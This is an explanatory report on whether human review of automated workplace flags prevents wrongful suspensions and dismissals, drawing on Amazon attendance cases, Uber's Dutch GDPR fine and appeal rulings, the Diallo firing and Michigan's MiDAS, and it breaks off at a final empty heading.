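# Human review of automated workplace flags: does a review queue prevent automated employment actions?

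## What are automated workplace flags and review queues?

An automated workplace flag is a software output that marks a worker or something they did as suspect. It can be an alert about a missed shift, a productivity score below a threshold, or a fraud label on a delivery driver's account. A review queue is the list of flags waiting for a person to examine them and decide what to do. The reviewer may decide on an employment action, which is a change that affects the worker, such as a warning, lost pay or shifts, suspension, deactivation of an account on a labour platform, or dismissal.

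The software lets one manager oversee far more people than he or she could watch in person. *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (Kantor, Weise and Ashford, 2021), a New York Times investigation republished by the human resources association SHRM, found that a single frontline manager in Amazon's newer warehouses could track 50, 75 or even 100 workers from a laptop, with automatic reports on anyone who was struggling. Software that judges this many people will sometimes be wrong, and many employers respond that a person reviews each flag before anything happens to the worker. How much this protects workers depends on the stage at which the review happens and what the reviewer can still change.

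### The path of an attendance flag

Attendance is a useful example because the underlying question seems so simple: was the person at work or not?

An automated workplace flag starts with monitoring data. For example, when a worker swipes a badge at the gate or clocks in on a phone, the system stores the time. Employers routinely collect such data. In *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) found in a survey of 70,316 people across the European Union that 37% of workers had their hours digitally monitored and 36% had their entry and exit monitored.

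An automated workplace flag is the output of a rule or statistical model that compares workplace data with what the employer expects. For attendance, a simple rule is enough. It flags an absence as unexcused if the schedule shows a shift, the gate shows no swipe and the leave system shows no approved leave.

In a process with review, the flag then enters the queue. A reviewer, who may be the worker's manager or a clerk in a distant office, either upholds the flag, accepting it as grounds for action, or rejects it, finding that it gives no such grounds. A person or program must then enter the decision in the employment record, the official data the employer uses to run payroll, access, scheduling and discipline. The effect on the worker comes from that record, and may be lower pay, a badge that no longer opens the gate, or a letter of dismissal.

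Real systems do not always follow this order. Better Balance's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), which the legal advocacy group filed in New York for the Amazon warehouse worker Cayla Lyster, describes a system that changes a worker's record before anyone asks why the worker was away. Hourly workers start with a bank of unpaid time off (UPT), and Amazon deducts hours from it for any absence or lateness that no other approved leave covers. Once the balance falls below zero, the worker receives an automatic email and has 48 hours to explain the absences satisfactorily or face discipline, up to and including dismissal. Amazon told the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints that a centralised team notifies workers of a negative balance and asks for a response "to prevent a negative UPT/attendance termination". The phrase suggests that a worker who does not reply can expect to lose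 the job.

Amazon disputes these allegations. Its spokesperson Kelly Nantel said that a dedicated team "reviews each request individually", as Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Attendance Policy Punishes Disability, Lawsuit Says* (2025) reported. She was referring to requests for accommodations, such as a chair for a worker who cannot stand all day. A company can review every such request carefully while nobody reviews the attendance flags that accumulate as the worker waits for an answer.

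Lyster's own case shows how much the outcome can depend on the kind of data a rule uses. She says that Amazon kept her off the job in late 2023 while it considered her request. On days when she made the 45-minute journey, swiped in and went straight home, she lost no hours from her balance and received no pay. During a second forced absence in 2024, she stayed at home, and Amazon deducted hours and repeatedly threatened her with dismissal. She did no work in either period, for the same reason, and the difference was that she had swiped her badge in the first.

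Sometimes the information that would clear a flagged worker is in another program. During the pandemic, staff at a back office in Pune, India, had to type approved leaves into Amazon's attendance software by hand. When they fell behind, people on approved leave received warnings that Amazon would fire them for abandoning their jobs, Kantor and colleagues reported. A follow-up, The New York Times' *Inside Amazon’s Worst Human Resources Problem*, found that entering leaves had taken 67 full-time employees in the autumn of 2020, and that Amazon had fired workers whom the attendance software wrongly marked as no-shows. Bethany Reyes, whom Amazon had put in charge of repairs, called the mistaken terminations "the most dire issue that you could have" and said the company was working to connect the programs. A reviewer who looked only at the attendance software would have upheld those flags in good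 faith. Corroboration means checking a flag against its underlying data or other evidence before acting on it, which here would have required opening the leave system.

### Who acts, and when

Employers combine software and people in three ways, and the phrase "human review" can cover more than one of them.

The software may act without any human involvement, changing a record or sending a notice when a rule is triggered. According to Lyster, Amazon's automatic warning emails work this way, even if a person takes over later.

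The software may also act first and leave a person free to reverse the action. Amazon's deductions of unpaid time off are an example, since the company says it refunds the hours once it approves an accommodation. Its measure of "time off task", the minutes in which a warehouse worker strays from the assigned job, worked similarly in 2021. The system counted those minutes against the worker by default, and managers had to enter an acceptable excuse, such as a broken machine, to override it. Most of those minutes probably led to no action. Kantor and colleagues found instructions for managers to address only the "top offender" in each department on each shift, and Amazon attributed fewer than 1% of its terminations in 2019 to slow work or time off task.

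In other systems, nothing happens until a person decides. Amazon's dashboard for office staff seems to work this way. It labels employees who average less than four hours a day in the office "Low-Time Badgers" and those who have not come in at all over eight weeks "Zero Badgers", according to The Hans India's *Amazon’s New Office-Tracking Tool Brings RTO Compliance Under the Microscope*. The company encourages managers to use their discretion before they take any formal step. The label does not by itself cut anyone's pay, but it may still affect the judgement of the manager who reads it through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself.

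A single product or company can use several of these arrangements, so each step that follows a flag has to be classified separately. For example, one attendance flag can automatically deduct hours and trigger a warning, but lead to dismissal only after a manager signs off. An employer that says "a person reviews every case" may be describing only the dismissal step. Lawmakers draw their own distinctions. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed California's No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or dismiss workers.

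### How common the software is

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) presents the broadest figures, from an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries. According to the OECD's summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of surveyed managers in the United States work at firms with at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averages 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and is 40% in Japan.

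Flags are less common than those numbers suggest. The survey covered 15 kinds of tool, including software that only allocates schedules or gives task instructions, and the OECD attributes the high totals to this broad definition. Monitoring tools, which supply the data for flags, have adoption rates of 67% in the four European countries and 32% in Japan, compared with 35% and 11% for tools that evaluate workers. In the United States, the rate is about 90% for all these categories. The OECD's *AI and work* adds that 76% of US managers report ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often have between three and five. Software used to sanction poor performance, the surveyed tool closest to this report's subject, has an adoption rate of 14% across all the countries.

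It is much harder to find out how often a person reviews a flag before the employer acts on it. Nearly 90% of the managers in the OECD survey said their firm had some measure to govern its tools, but the listed measures, such as audits, guidelines, complaint channels and consultation with workers, did not include review of individual outputs. Among managers who used the tools, 28% were concerned that accountability was unclear when a decision turned out wrong, which was the most common concern.

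A 2025 ResumeBuilder poll addresses the question directly, but it deserves little weight. In the poll, 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, such as raises and terminations, and a fifth of those, or about 12% of all the managers polled, let it make final decisions with no human input. Labour and privacy groups that backed the California law cited the poll. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 947* (2026), includes the claim as part of the supporters' argument and does not describe how the poll chose its respondents.

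### Right flags, wrong flags and precision

A flag is right if the worker did what it alleges and wrong if the worker did not. A wrong flag can still rest on an accurate measurement. The Assembly Committee repeats the case of a company whose cameras in delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost some of them a bonus. The other cars really were too close, but the drivers had not driven badly. In Better Balance's *Class Action Complaint & Jury Demand* (2026), a second suit against Amazon, the former warehouse worker Kristina Green alleges that the company counted the time she spent pumping breast milk in its lactation room as "inactive", flagged her for excessive time off task and threatened to dismiss her. If so, the recorded time may have been accurate to the second, but the flag was wrong because it treated a protected break as neglect of work.

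An example with invented numbers shows how many wrong flags a seemingly good system can produce. Suppose an employer has 10,000 workers, and 1% of them, or 100 people, have committed some kind of misconduct. The software flags 90% of the guilty workers and 5% of the innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

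The queue holds 585 flags, of which 90 are right and 495 wrong. Precision is the share of all flags that are right flags:

precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

A vendor could truthfully advertise that this software clears 95% of innocent workers, even though about 85% of the people in the queue are innocent. The first percentage is a share of the 9,900 innocent workers, and the second is a share of the 585 flagged workers. Because innocent workers outnumber guilty ones by 99 to 1, a 5% error rate among them produces 495 wrong flags, compared with 90 right ones.

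### What a queue must do to prevent wrongful actions

If the employer acted on every flag, it would punish 495 innocent people. A review queue can prevent that only if three conditions hold.

Human review can prevent harm only if nothing happens to the worker before the review. Suppose each flag stops the worker's pay until someone has looked at it. Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake can then only shorten the time that 495 innocent people go without pay, and a longer queue means they lose more.

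The reviewer must also reject wrong flags at a higher rate than right ones. A reviewer who rejects half the queue at random doesn't meet this condition. About 45 right flags and 247 wrong ones survive, so precision among the upheld flags is still 15%, and the employer could have had the same result by deleting every other flag. A reviewer who upholds all 585 flags does no better, although a person has now signed off on every resulting action. If that reviewer never examined the flags in a way that could have led to a rejection, the practice is rubber-stamping, because the software effectively made the decisions that were formally attributed to a person.

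Even a skilled reviewer may leave many innocent workers to be punished. Suppose a system raises 90 right flags and 495 wrong ones, and the reviewer upholds 90% of the right flags and 20% of the wrong ones. That leaves 81 right flags and 99 wrong ones. The review spares 396 innocent workers, which is a large gain, but more than half of those the employer then punishes did nothing wrong. Rejecting wrong flags more often than right ones is therefore only the minimum for a useful review. How much more an employer should demand depends on what is at stake for the worker, since an error rate that might be tolerable for a request to explain an absence is hard to defend for a dismissal.

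Finally, a rejection has to take effect and reverse anything the flag has already done. Employment records do not always match decisions. Thalia Morales, a worker at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, told Kantor and colleagues that the company fired her after an argument, but its app soon notified her that she was missing work. The termination had not gone through properly, and she went back to her job. That error favoured the worker, but the same kind of error can leave a rejected flag in force. If one rejection in ten never reached the employment record, about 50 innocent workers would still bear the consequences even if a reviewer judged all 585 flags correctly.

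Undoing the effects of a flag can take more than cancelling the latest action, especially where penalties accumulate. A Better Balance alleges that Amazon routinely fails to refund unpaid time off after approving an accommodation. A worker may keep their job after the first warning but never get the wrongly deducted hours back, which leaves them closer to the threshold than they should be the next time a bus is late or a child is sick.

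## Can an action take effect before anyone reviews the flag?

Yes, and Uber is the best-documented example. On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), decided to fine the company €824,990,000 because its software had blocked drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 before anyone assessed their cases. The fine was issued under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone when they significantly affect someone. Uber has appealed, and *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a European Data Protection Board summary dated 8 October 2026, notes that there is no final court ruling yet.

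### How Uber blocked drivers

Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. If it detected signs of fraud or a driver's ratings were too low, it automatically deactivated the account. The AP said, "There was no human assessment here" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *When the Algorithm Fires You*).

The fraud blocks were temporary. According to a Reuters report on CNA, a Singaporean news site, a driver could be blocked if the system concluded that they had taken an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare or had accepted a trip without intending to complete it, among other reasons. Both conclusions depend on the driver's intent, which a phone cannot record. A driver avoiding a closed road may leave the same trail on a map as one padding the fare, and a trip that never took place is weak evidence of what the driver intended when accepting it.

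Low ratings could lead to a temporary block and, if they persisted, to a permanent one. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority, reports that the AP found no human intervention in either the ratings blocks or the fraud blocks. CNIL cooperated with the AP on the case.

Uber defends each kind of block differently. The table combines its replies in the Reuters report with the end dates a spokesperson gave in Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

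| Reason for the block | Duration | The AP's finding | Uber's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Temporary | Automatic | Usually brief, with human review before any permanent deactivation; ended in 2021 |
| Low ratings | Temporary | Automatic | Ratings-based deactivations ended in 2022 |
| Persistently low ratings | Permanent | Automatic | Uber never automated permanent deactivations |

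The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the permanent blocks. In its reported replies, Uber does not deny that software imposed temporary ones, and a promise of human review before permanent deactivation does not rule out a driver losing access before that review. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court considered the separate question of whether the people who then reviewed such cases did more than sign off.

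### What remains in dispute

Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reported Uber as saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivated accounts through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. Reuters reported Uber as saying that it never automated such decisions. Both are journalists' paraphrases, so the difference may come from the reporting rather than from Uber's position, and it would be unwise to treat the first version as an admission.

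If a person decided each permanent deactivation, Uber should have records that could settle the question by showing who made the decision, when, and what evidence that person saw. *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, from The Next Web, points out that neither side has published the full decision, so the public can't check this yet. Both accounts could also be partly right, because a temporary block that nobody lifts has the same effect as a permanent one, even if no program labelled it permanent.

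Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate to the number of people affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If those were the only drivers affected, the fine would be about €6.5 million per driver. But the count of 126 covers only one year of a five-year period and excludes all fraud blocks, and the AP has not published its own total. The case began with a complaint from 171 drivers in France alone, though Uber may not have blocked all of them, because the complaint also concerned how it handled their data.

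The size of the fine is poor evidence of how many drivers lost work, because the AP did not calculate it per driver. European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts this fine at about 1.85% of Uber's turnover for 2025.

Uber was fined for letting software make the decision and for telling drivers too little about it. Under that reasoning, automatically blocking a driver who really had cheated passengers would also count against Uber. So although the case is strong evidence that actions took effect before review, it is weak evidence of how often they affected innocent drivers.

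### How long it took to put right

Uber says most fraud blocks were brief, so some process must have restored the accounts, but it is unclear whether a person did this or the software lifted the blocks by itself. PersonalData.IO, the Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data, says in its press release *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) that deactivation came without warning or any opportunity to appeal. In a statement to Just Auto, a trade publication, Uber refers to human reviews, safeguards and a right to appeal, but describes them in the present tense. Paganini notes that the court will have to determine whether those protections existed when the blocks happened.

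Official correction has been slow for the drivers. CNIL received their complaint in 2020 from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, and passed the case to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 over other uses of drivers' data, and Uber is contesting both. Uber says it stopped the fraud blocks five years before the AP ruled on them. The ruling has not brought the drivers compensation, and PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Reuters that the group is preparing a class action to seek it.

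### A dismissal that managers could not stop

Uber's block took effect before anyone reviewed the flag. In the case of Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in the United States, several people noticed the mistake early but could not stop what followed.

Diallo's *The Machine Fired Me* dates the events to 2017, and HRM Online's *A man's story about being fired by a machine* (2018) retells his account. His key card failed at the entrance, and a security guard let him in. The next day the card failed at the car park, his computer logged him out, and his recruiter rang to ask if he was all right, because she had received an email saying he had been terminated. His manager had heard nothing about it. Everyone assumed a technical fault, and he came to work the following day. After lunch, two guards arrived at his desk with an emailed order to escort him from the building.

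This happened because Diallo's previous manager had apparently not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The company had laid off the manager, who was working out his notice from home. The system then treated Diallo as a former employee. "Each order completion triggers another order", he explained in a report preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases. The order to disable his key card could not be reversed, and once the card was disabled, the system emailed security about a recently dismissed employee.

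People were involved from the start. The guards read the email and followed its instructions, and by the second day the manager knew that she had not dismissed anyone. Nexa, a research centre in Turin, reproduced a passage of Diallo's original post in which the director is furious and demands to know who is sending the emails. It then took three weeks to find the cause and let Diallo return. During that time he was copied into messages as his case went to more and more senior people, and he received no pay.

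The details come from Diallo alone, and his description of a "completely autonomous system" needs some care. The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* argues that the fault lay in the absence of artificial intelligence, since simple programs carried out fixed steps without any understanding of the situation. That seems right about the software. A more capable program might have flagged that a man whose contract had lapsed was still coming to work with his manager's approval. But people around Diallo already understood the situation. They lacked a way to cancel the orders, and more capable software would not necessarily have given them one.

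His case also shows how a company could carefully review every fraud and misconduct flag and still dismiss someone over a missing record. A missing entry in Diallo's employment record triggered his dismissal, which followed as routine administration. Nobody had accused him of anything, so there was no suspicion for a reviewer to examine.

Amazon's mistaken no-show dismissals had a similar cause. Information missing from one program made workers appear absent in another. Connecting the programs, as Amazon set out to do, could prevent new errors of this kind but would not by itself identify the workers already dismissed by mistake.

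### Why a suspension is already an employment action

A driver who is paid by the trip loses income as soon as they are suspended, although employers often describe a suspension before review as a neutral pause while they establish the facts. CNIL says the blocks significantly affected drivers because they could no longer offer rides or generate revenue, so the AP's finding covers temporary blocks as well as permanent ones. Just Auto reported a statement by the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, that such decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". On that view, even a careful review comes too late if it begins after the block.

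Short suspensions can still add up to a large loss. The invented employer in the previous section has software that raises 90 correct flags and 495 wrong ones. Suppose all 585 arrive together, each suspends the worker immediately, and the reviewers can examine 50 a day without error. They need almost 12 days to clear the queue, so the average worker waits nearly six. The 495 innocent workers lose about 2,900 days of work, or roughly €290,000 at €100 a day, although the employer can still report that its reviewers upheld no wrong flags.

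If the reviewers reached each flag within an hour, the same workers would lose 495 hours in total. The harm from Uber's fraud blocks therefore depends partly on whether they were usually brief, as Uber claimed. Assessing that harm would require knowing how many blocks there were and how long they lasted, including the unusually long ones, because some drivers could have waited weeks even if a typical block lasted an hour.

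Suspending a worker without pay until the review also shifts the cost of delay from the employer to the worker. An employer that lets a flagged worker keep working may be paying someone who is cheating it, which gives it a reason to hire enough reviewers. It has less reason to do so if the worker is suspended without pay. If nobody reviews the flag, an automatic block leaves the worker without work, whereas a flag alone normally leaves the worker's position unchanged.

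Some of the harm outlasts the suspension. Diallo's colleagues had seen guards walk him out, and he had to keep explaining his absence and return. HRM Online reports that they became distant, although his manager supported him, and that he eventually left a job he had enjoyed. Even full back pay would not have repaired this harm. An employee suspended on full pay is better off than a blocked driver, but may face the same suspicion afterwards.

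### When suspending first may be justified

In some cases, though, waiting for a reviewer would be reckless. If a passenger reports that a driver has just assaulted her, few people would want the company to keep sending that driver passengers overnight until the review team starts work. Fraud can also be urgent, because someone who opened an account to steal may withdraw the money and disappear before anyone reads the flag, and warning them would only give them a reason to act sooner.

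Uber's general policy still allows it to suspend drivers before a final decision. Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a set of slides on the website of Minnesota's labour department, states that drivers may lose access to the app during an investigation, which may lead to restored access or permanent deactivation. This may not be the practice that the AP condemned, because a person may open the investigation and decide to block the driver in the meantime, so that someone has looked at the case, if only briefly, before the block.

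How urgent a case must be depends on how reliable the flags are. Let *p* be the precision of the flags, *H* the harm that a day's suspension prevents when the flag is right, and *L* the worker's loss from that day when the flag is wrong. On average, suspending first prevents more harm than it causes only if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

With 90 correct flags for every 495 wrong ones, blocking every flagged driver is justified only if *H* is more than 5.5 times *L*. If an innocent driver loses €100 a day, each guilty driver would have to be doing more than €550 of damage a day.

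A credible report of violence could easily meet that test, even if most such reports turned out to be mistaken, but a flag for inflated fares usually would not. If a driver adds €3 to each of ten fares a day, passengers lose €30 a day, and about 77% of flags would have to be correct for immediate suspension to do more good than harm. Waiting also does less harm because passengers can get their money back later. In such cases, the company could hold back the disputed part of the fare and let the driver keep working.

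The formula is crude because it gives no weight to what a guilty worker loses and requires someone to put a number on the harm of an assault. An average can also hide large differences between types of flag, since software may be right about stolen accounts nine times in ten and about detours one time in ten. But to use even a rough version, an employer has to estimate the precision of each type of flag before attaching an automatic block to it, and "suspected fraud" is too broad a category for that estimate.

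According to its slides, Uber temporarily blocks drivers whose documents or vehicle papers have expired, and they can return once they fix the problem. This type of block looks easy to defend because an expiry date requires no guess about anyone's intentions, and an uninsured or unlicensed driver is a danger to others. But the flag depends on an accurate record, and a driver whose renewed licence nobody has entered in the system is in much the same position as Diallo.

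By contrast, the slides list cancellation rates among the things that do not lead to deactivation. Under the fraud rules it used in Europe a few years earlier, Uber could block drivers who accepted trips without intending to complete them. These policies do not conflict, because they applied at different times and in different places, but a driver who often cancels may look very similar in the data to one who never intended to complete the trips. The case for acting immediately is weaker when the accusation depends entirely on the driver's intent.

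The case for acting before review is weakest for low ratings. A driver's average falls over many trips, which leaves time to warn the driver and have someone read the complaints before the driver loses access. Waiting another day would rarely matter, and the company could act immediately on any complaint that alleged something dangerous. Yet the AP says that software took its most severe action over low ratings, permanently removing some drivers.

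An employer that suspends workers before review can pay them for the time they lost whenever a reviewer rejects the flag. This leaves wrongly flagged workers closer to where they would have been without the suspension, and it gives the employer a financial reason to review quickly and switch off rules that are often wrong. If the back pay is too expensive, that suggests the flags are imprecise.

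## What have examinations of real review processes found?

Uber's software temporarily blocked some drivers before anyone had looked at their cases, which led to the 2026 fine. Uber said that people did investigate before it permanently closed an account over fraud. The Amsterdam District Court accepted that claim in March 2021. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it for three of the four drivers in the case, although Uber had described largely the same procedure to both courts.

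### The procedure Uber described

Uber had told each of the four drivers that it was closing their account for fraud and that the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis of the appeal by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software called ERAF looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its operational risk team then decided what to do. Uber said its internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. According to DP Tribune, both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, and a third investigated if they disagreed.

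If the reviewers worked this way, the procedure could prevent many wrongful dismissals. The skilled reviewer in the earlier invented example upheld 20% of the 495 wrong flags, so 99 innocent workers would be punished. If two reviewers of the same ability judged each flag independently and a third broke ties, about 51 would be punished, and about 87 of the 90 correct flags would still be upheld.

That improvement depends on the reviewers working independently. If the second reviewer copies the first, all 99 innocent workers still face punishment, even though two people have signed each decision. The result is similar if both reviewers look only at the software's output, because whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other. So it matters a lot what Uber's reviewers looked at.

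### Why the lower court accepted it

The District Court accepted Uber's explanation of how its risk team worked without examining it. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that under Dutch civil procedure, a court treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it. The drivers had argued that Uber's decisions were automated, but the court held that they had not contested Uber's explanation. From that explanation, it concluded that there had been "meaningful human intervention", as quoted from the ruling in De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

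The legal scholars Gellert and colleagues called the case "clear-cut" because a whole team had made the decisions. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* quotes an Uber spokesperson saying the court had "confirmed that Uber's processes have meaningful human involvement". But the court had accepted an undisputed description of those processes, which is much weaker evidence than an inspection of the reviewers' work.

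The drivers were also in a weak position to dispute it. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which supported them, complained that the court expected workers to show that a decision was automated before they could demand information about it. A driver who receives a message about fraud does not know who read the file, or whether anyone did, while Uber had the records that could show this.

The court found that Uber had not told two of the four drivers which fraudulent acts had led it to close their accounts. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that the court ordered the company to give them the personal data behind the decision so that they could check it. The court accepted that reviewers had weighed the facts of these two cases, although Uber had not told the drivers what those facts were.

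In one of the other cases, Uber gave a much fuller explanation. It said the driver had used software to see passengers' destinations before accepting trips, which made it possible to pick the most expensive trips. Uber warned the driver, who used the software again a few days later, and the company then investigated a second time before closing the driver's account. An outsider could check this explanation, because the warning and the second investigation should both have left dated records.

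A separate Dutch judgment from 2021 went against Uber but reveals even less about its reviewers. The Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver on the ground that their removal was based solely on automated processing. IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* quotes Uber's reply that this was a default judgment made in its absence, "automatic and not considered". By the spring of 2021, each side had a ruling to cite, but neither court had tested evidence of what the reviewers did.

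### What the appeal court found missing

Uber claimed that one or more people from its risk team in Kraków, Poland, had investigated each case by hand after receiving a fraud signal. The Court of Appeal concluded that Uber had not shown this work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

It reached that conclusion for several reasons. Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions on these drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber also did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. There was also no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond.

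The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, before deciding whether to close the account. This gap is especially significant because a team that seriously considers whether people are guilty should sometimes clear them, and a company with a working review process should be able to produce a few such cases.

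The court found it plausible, however, that a human had really intervened in the fourth driver's case, because Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account and nobody disputed this. Uber's message to this driver also described the conduct behind the decision, while its messages to the other three gave no specifics. TaxiPoint repeats the drivers' organisations' description of all four as "effectively 'robo-fired'", but BDK Advokati's account shows that the court made that finding for only three.

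An interview is useful evidence because it gives the reviewer information that was not in the flag. The driver may explain an odd pattern of trips or point to a record that the software missed. However, a reviewer can hold an interview after already reaching a decision, and the court decided only that human intervention was plausible in this case. It did not assess the quality of the interview.

The consequences for the drivers were severe enough to justify a serious review. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023) reproduces a passage in which the court noted that they could no longer earn income through the app or recover what they had invested in the work. An accusation of fraud could also endanger a driver's taxi licence, and in an August 2020 email Uber raised the possibility of notifying the police.

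### How much the judgment proves

The judgment is good evidence that a detailed description of human review can hide how little review takes place. Uber had a strong incentive to show the court a convincing review, and it had access to the files, protocols and employees. If its team had regularly rejected flags, Uber would probably have presented evidence of that.

The court found that Uber had not proved its case. It did not observe reviewers approving flags without reading them, and the Kraków team may have done more than Uber showed. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", and added that the rulings concerned only a few UK drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020. Three cases cannot establish how the team treated thousands of other drivers, particularly as these three were not a random sample.

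The court's finding concerned how Uber made its decisions. The court did not find that the drivers were innocent, although Worker Info Exchange, which brought the case on their behalf, describes them that way and calls the accusations spurious. A reviewer can rubber-stamp a correct flag as easily as an incorrect one, so the judgment can't be used to estimate the flags' precision.

Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers, emphasises that the appeal court rejected Uber's reliance on "humans in the loop". Its summary is not neutral, because its member Jacob Turner had advised the drivers' lawyer, but it identifies the important change between the two rulings. The lower court was satisfied that people took part, whereas the appeal court wanted evidence that they could have changed the result.

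### What a reviewer could have checked

One of the flags became public six months later, when the drivers returned to court, saying Uber had still not explained its decisions. *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023), a TechCrunch report, describes the rule that flagged one driver. The software compared the number of cancelled rides for which he had received a cancellation fee with the number of rides he had completed over a given period. He had collected fees on a disproportionate number of rides within a short time, so the rule flagged possible cancellation-fee fraud.

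A reviewer who looked at those numbers could confirm only that the software had calculated them correctly. The same ratio could come from a driver who deliberately provokes cancellations or from one who waits outside a busy station, where passengers often give up and take the nearest taxi. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need other evidence, such as whether the driver had travelled towards the passengers, what messages they had exchanged and what the driver said when asked. The court did not decide whether this driver had committed fraud, so it is unknown whether such evidence would have cleared him.

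The driver also wanted to know what ratio Uber considered suspicious. The judge agreed that Uber could keep this threshold secret, because drivers who knew it could cheat up to just below it. That is a reasonable concern, but the secrecy makes the reviewer more important. A driver who does not know the threshold cannot argue that he barely crossed it or that the period was unusual, so someone inside the company has to notice these things.

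For two other drivers, Uber had provided no information about the automated flags and had given further details only about the human review that followed, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. The court held that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal ruling. Penalties of €4,000 a day had already reached €584,000, and the judge refused to cap them. She suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing how its business worked.

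In response, an Uber spokesperson repeated to TechCrunch that specially trained staff had reviewed the flagged accounts, and said the court had confirmed this. People probably did handle these cases, and the Court of Appeal had not said otherwise, but it objected that Uber had failed to show they did anything of substance.

The Court of Appeal's reasoning makes such examinations harder in other cases. Metikoš, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, points out in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) that the court limited the right to an explanation of an algorithm to fully automated decisions. The driver who had been interviewed lost the request for information. Under this reading, an employer that shows some real human involvement may not have to explain the flag, even if the flag strongly influenced the reviewer. Metikoš prefers the broader Austrian interpretation, under which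 a person could obtain an explanation in such a case too.

### Flags that never reached a reviewer

The appeal court ruled the same day on Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that drivers had also sued in Amsterdam. Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile for each driver. TaxiPoint reports that the company used both in automated decisions about allocating work and fares, and that the court ordered it to disclose meaningful information about them.

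A score used in this way may harm a worker without producing a case to review. If a driver with a high fraud score receives fewer or less profitable trips, he loses income, but nobody has suspended him and there may be no decision he can identify and challenge.

When Ola's software classified a ride as invalid, it imposed a penalty or deduction on the driver. In 2021, the District Court found that no person played a significant part in this and ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision. Both companies argued on appeal that explaining their systems would expose trade secrets and help people evade fraud controls. The appeal court considered it disproportionate to withhold everything, since the companies could provide partial information without revealing the details.

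### Michigan's two groups of fraud cases

The Amsterdam rulings contain little evidence about how often reviewers reach the wrong answer. A Michigan system allows a rough comparison, although it flagged people claiming unemployment benefits rather than employees. Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay benefits and pay heavy penalties.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between what claimants had reported and wage information from their employers. It sent questionnaires to people it flagged, and could issue a fraud finding if they did not reply. Employees had some role in some decisions and none in others.

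The agency later reviewed decisions from the system's first two years and reversed most of the fully automated fraud findings. It reversed a smaller but still large share of the findings that involved staff. This difference does not establish how much human review helped, because nobody had assigned cases to software or staff at random, and the two groups may have differed before any employee opened a file.

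Suppose the software decides all cases in which the claimant never replied, and 90% of its fraud findings are wrong. Staff receive the cases in which the claimant did reply. The replies make guilt clearer, so only 45% of those flags are wrong. If staff uphold every flag, their error rate will be half the software's, even though their review cleared no one.

The comparison could instead understate how many mistakes staff prevented, if they received the cases that were hardest to judge. It cannot establish how much they helped without information on why each case went to an employee, what that employee examined and how many flags he or she rejected. It does show that staff involvement did not guarantee a correct result, since so many of their findings were overturned when reviewed again.

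### What appeals can and cannot reveal

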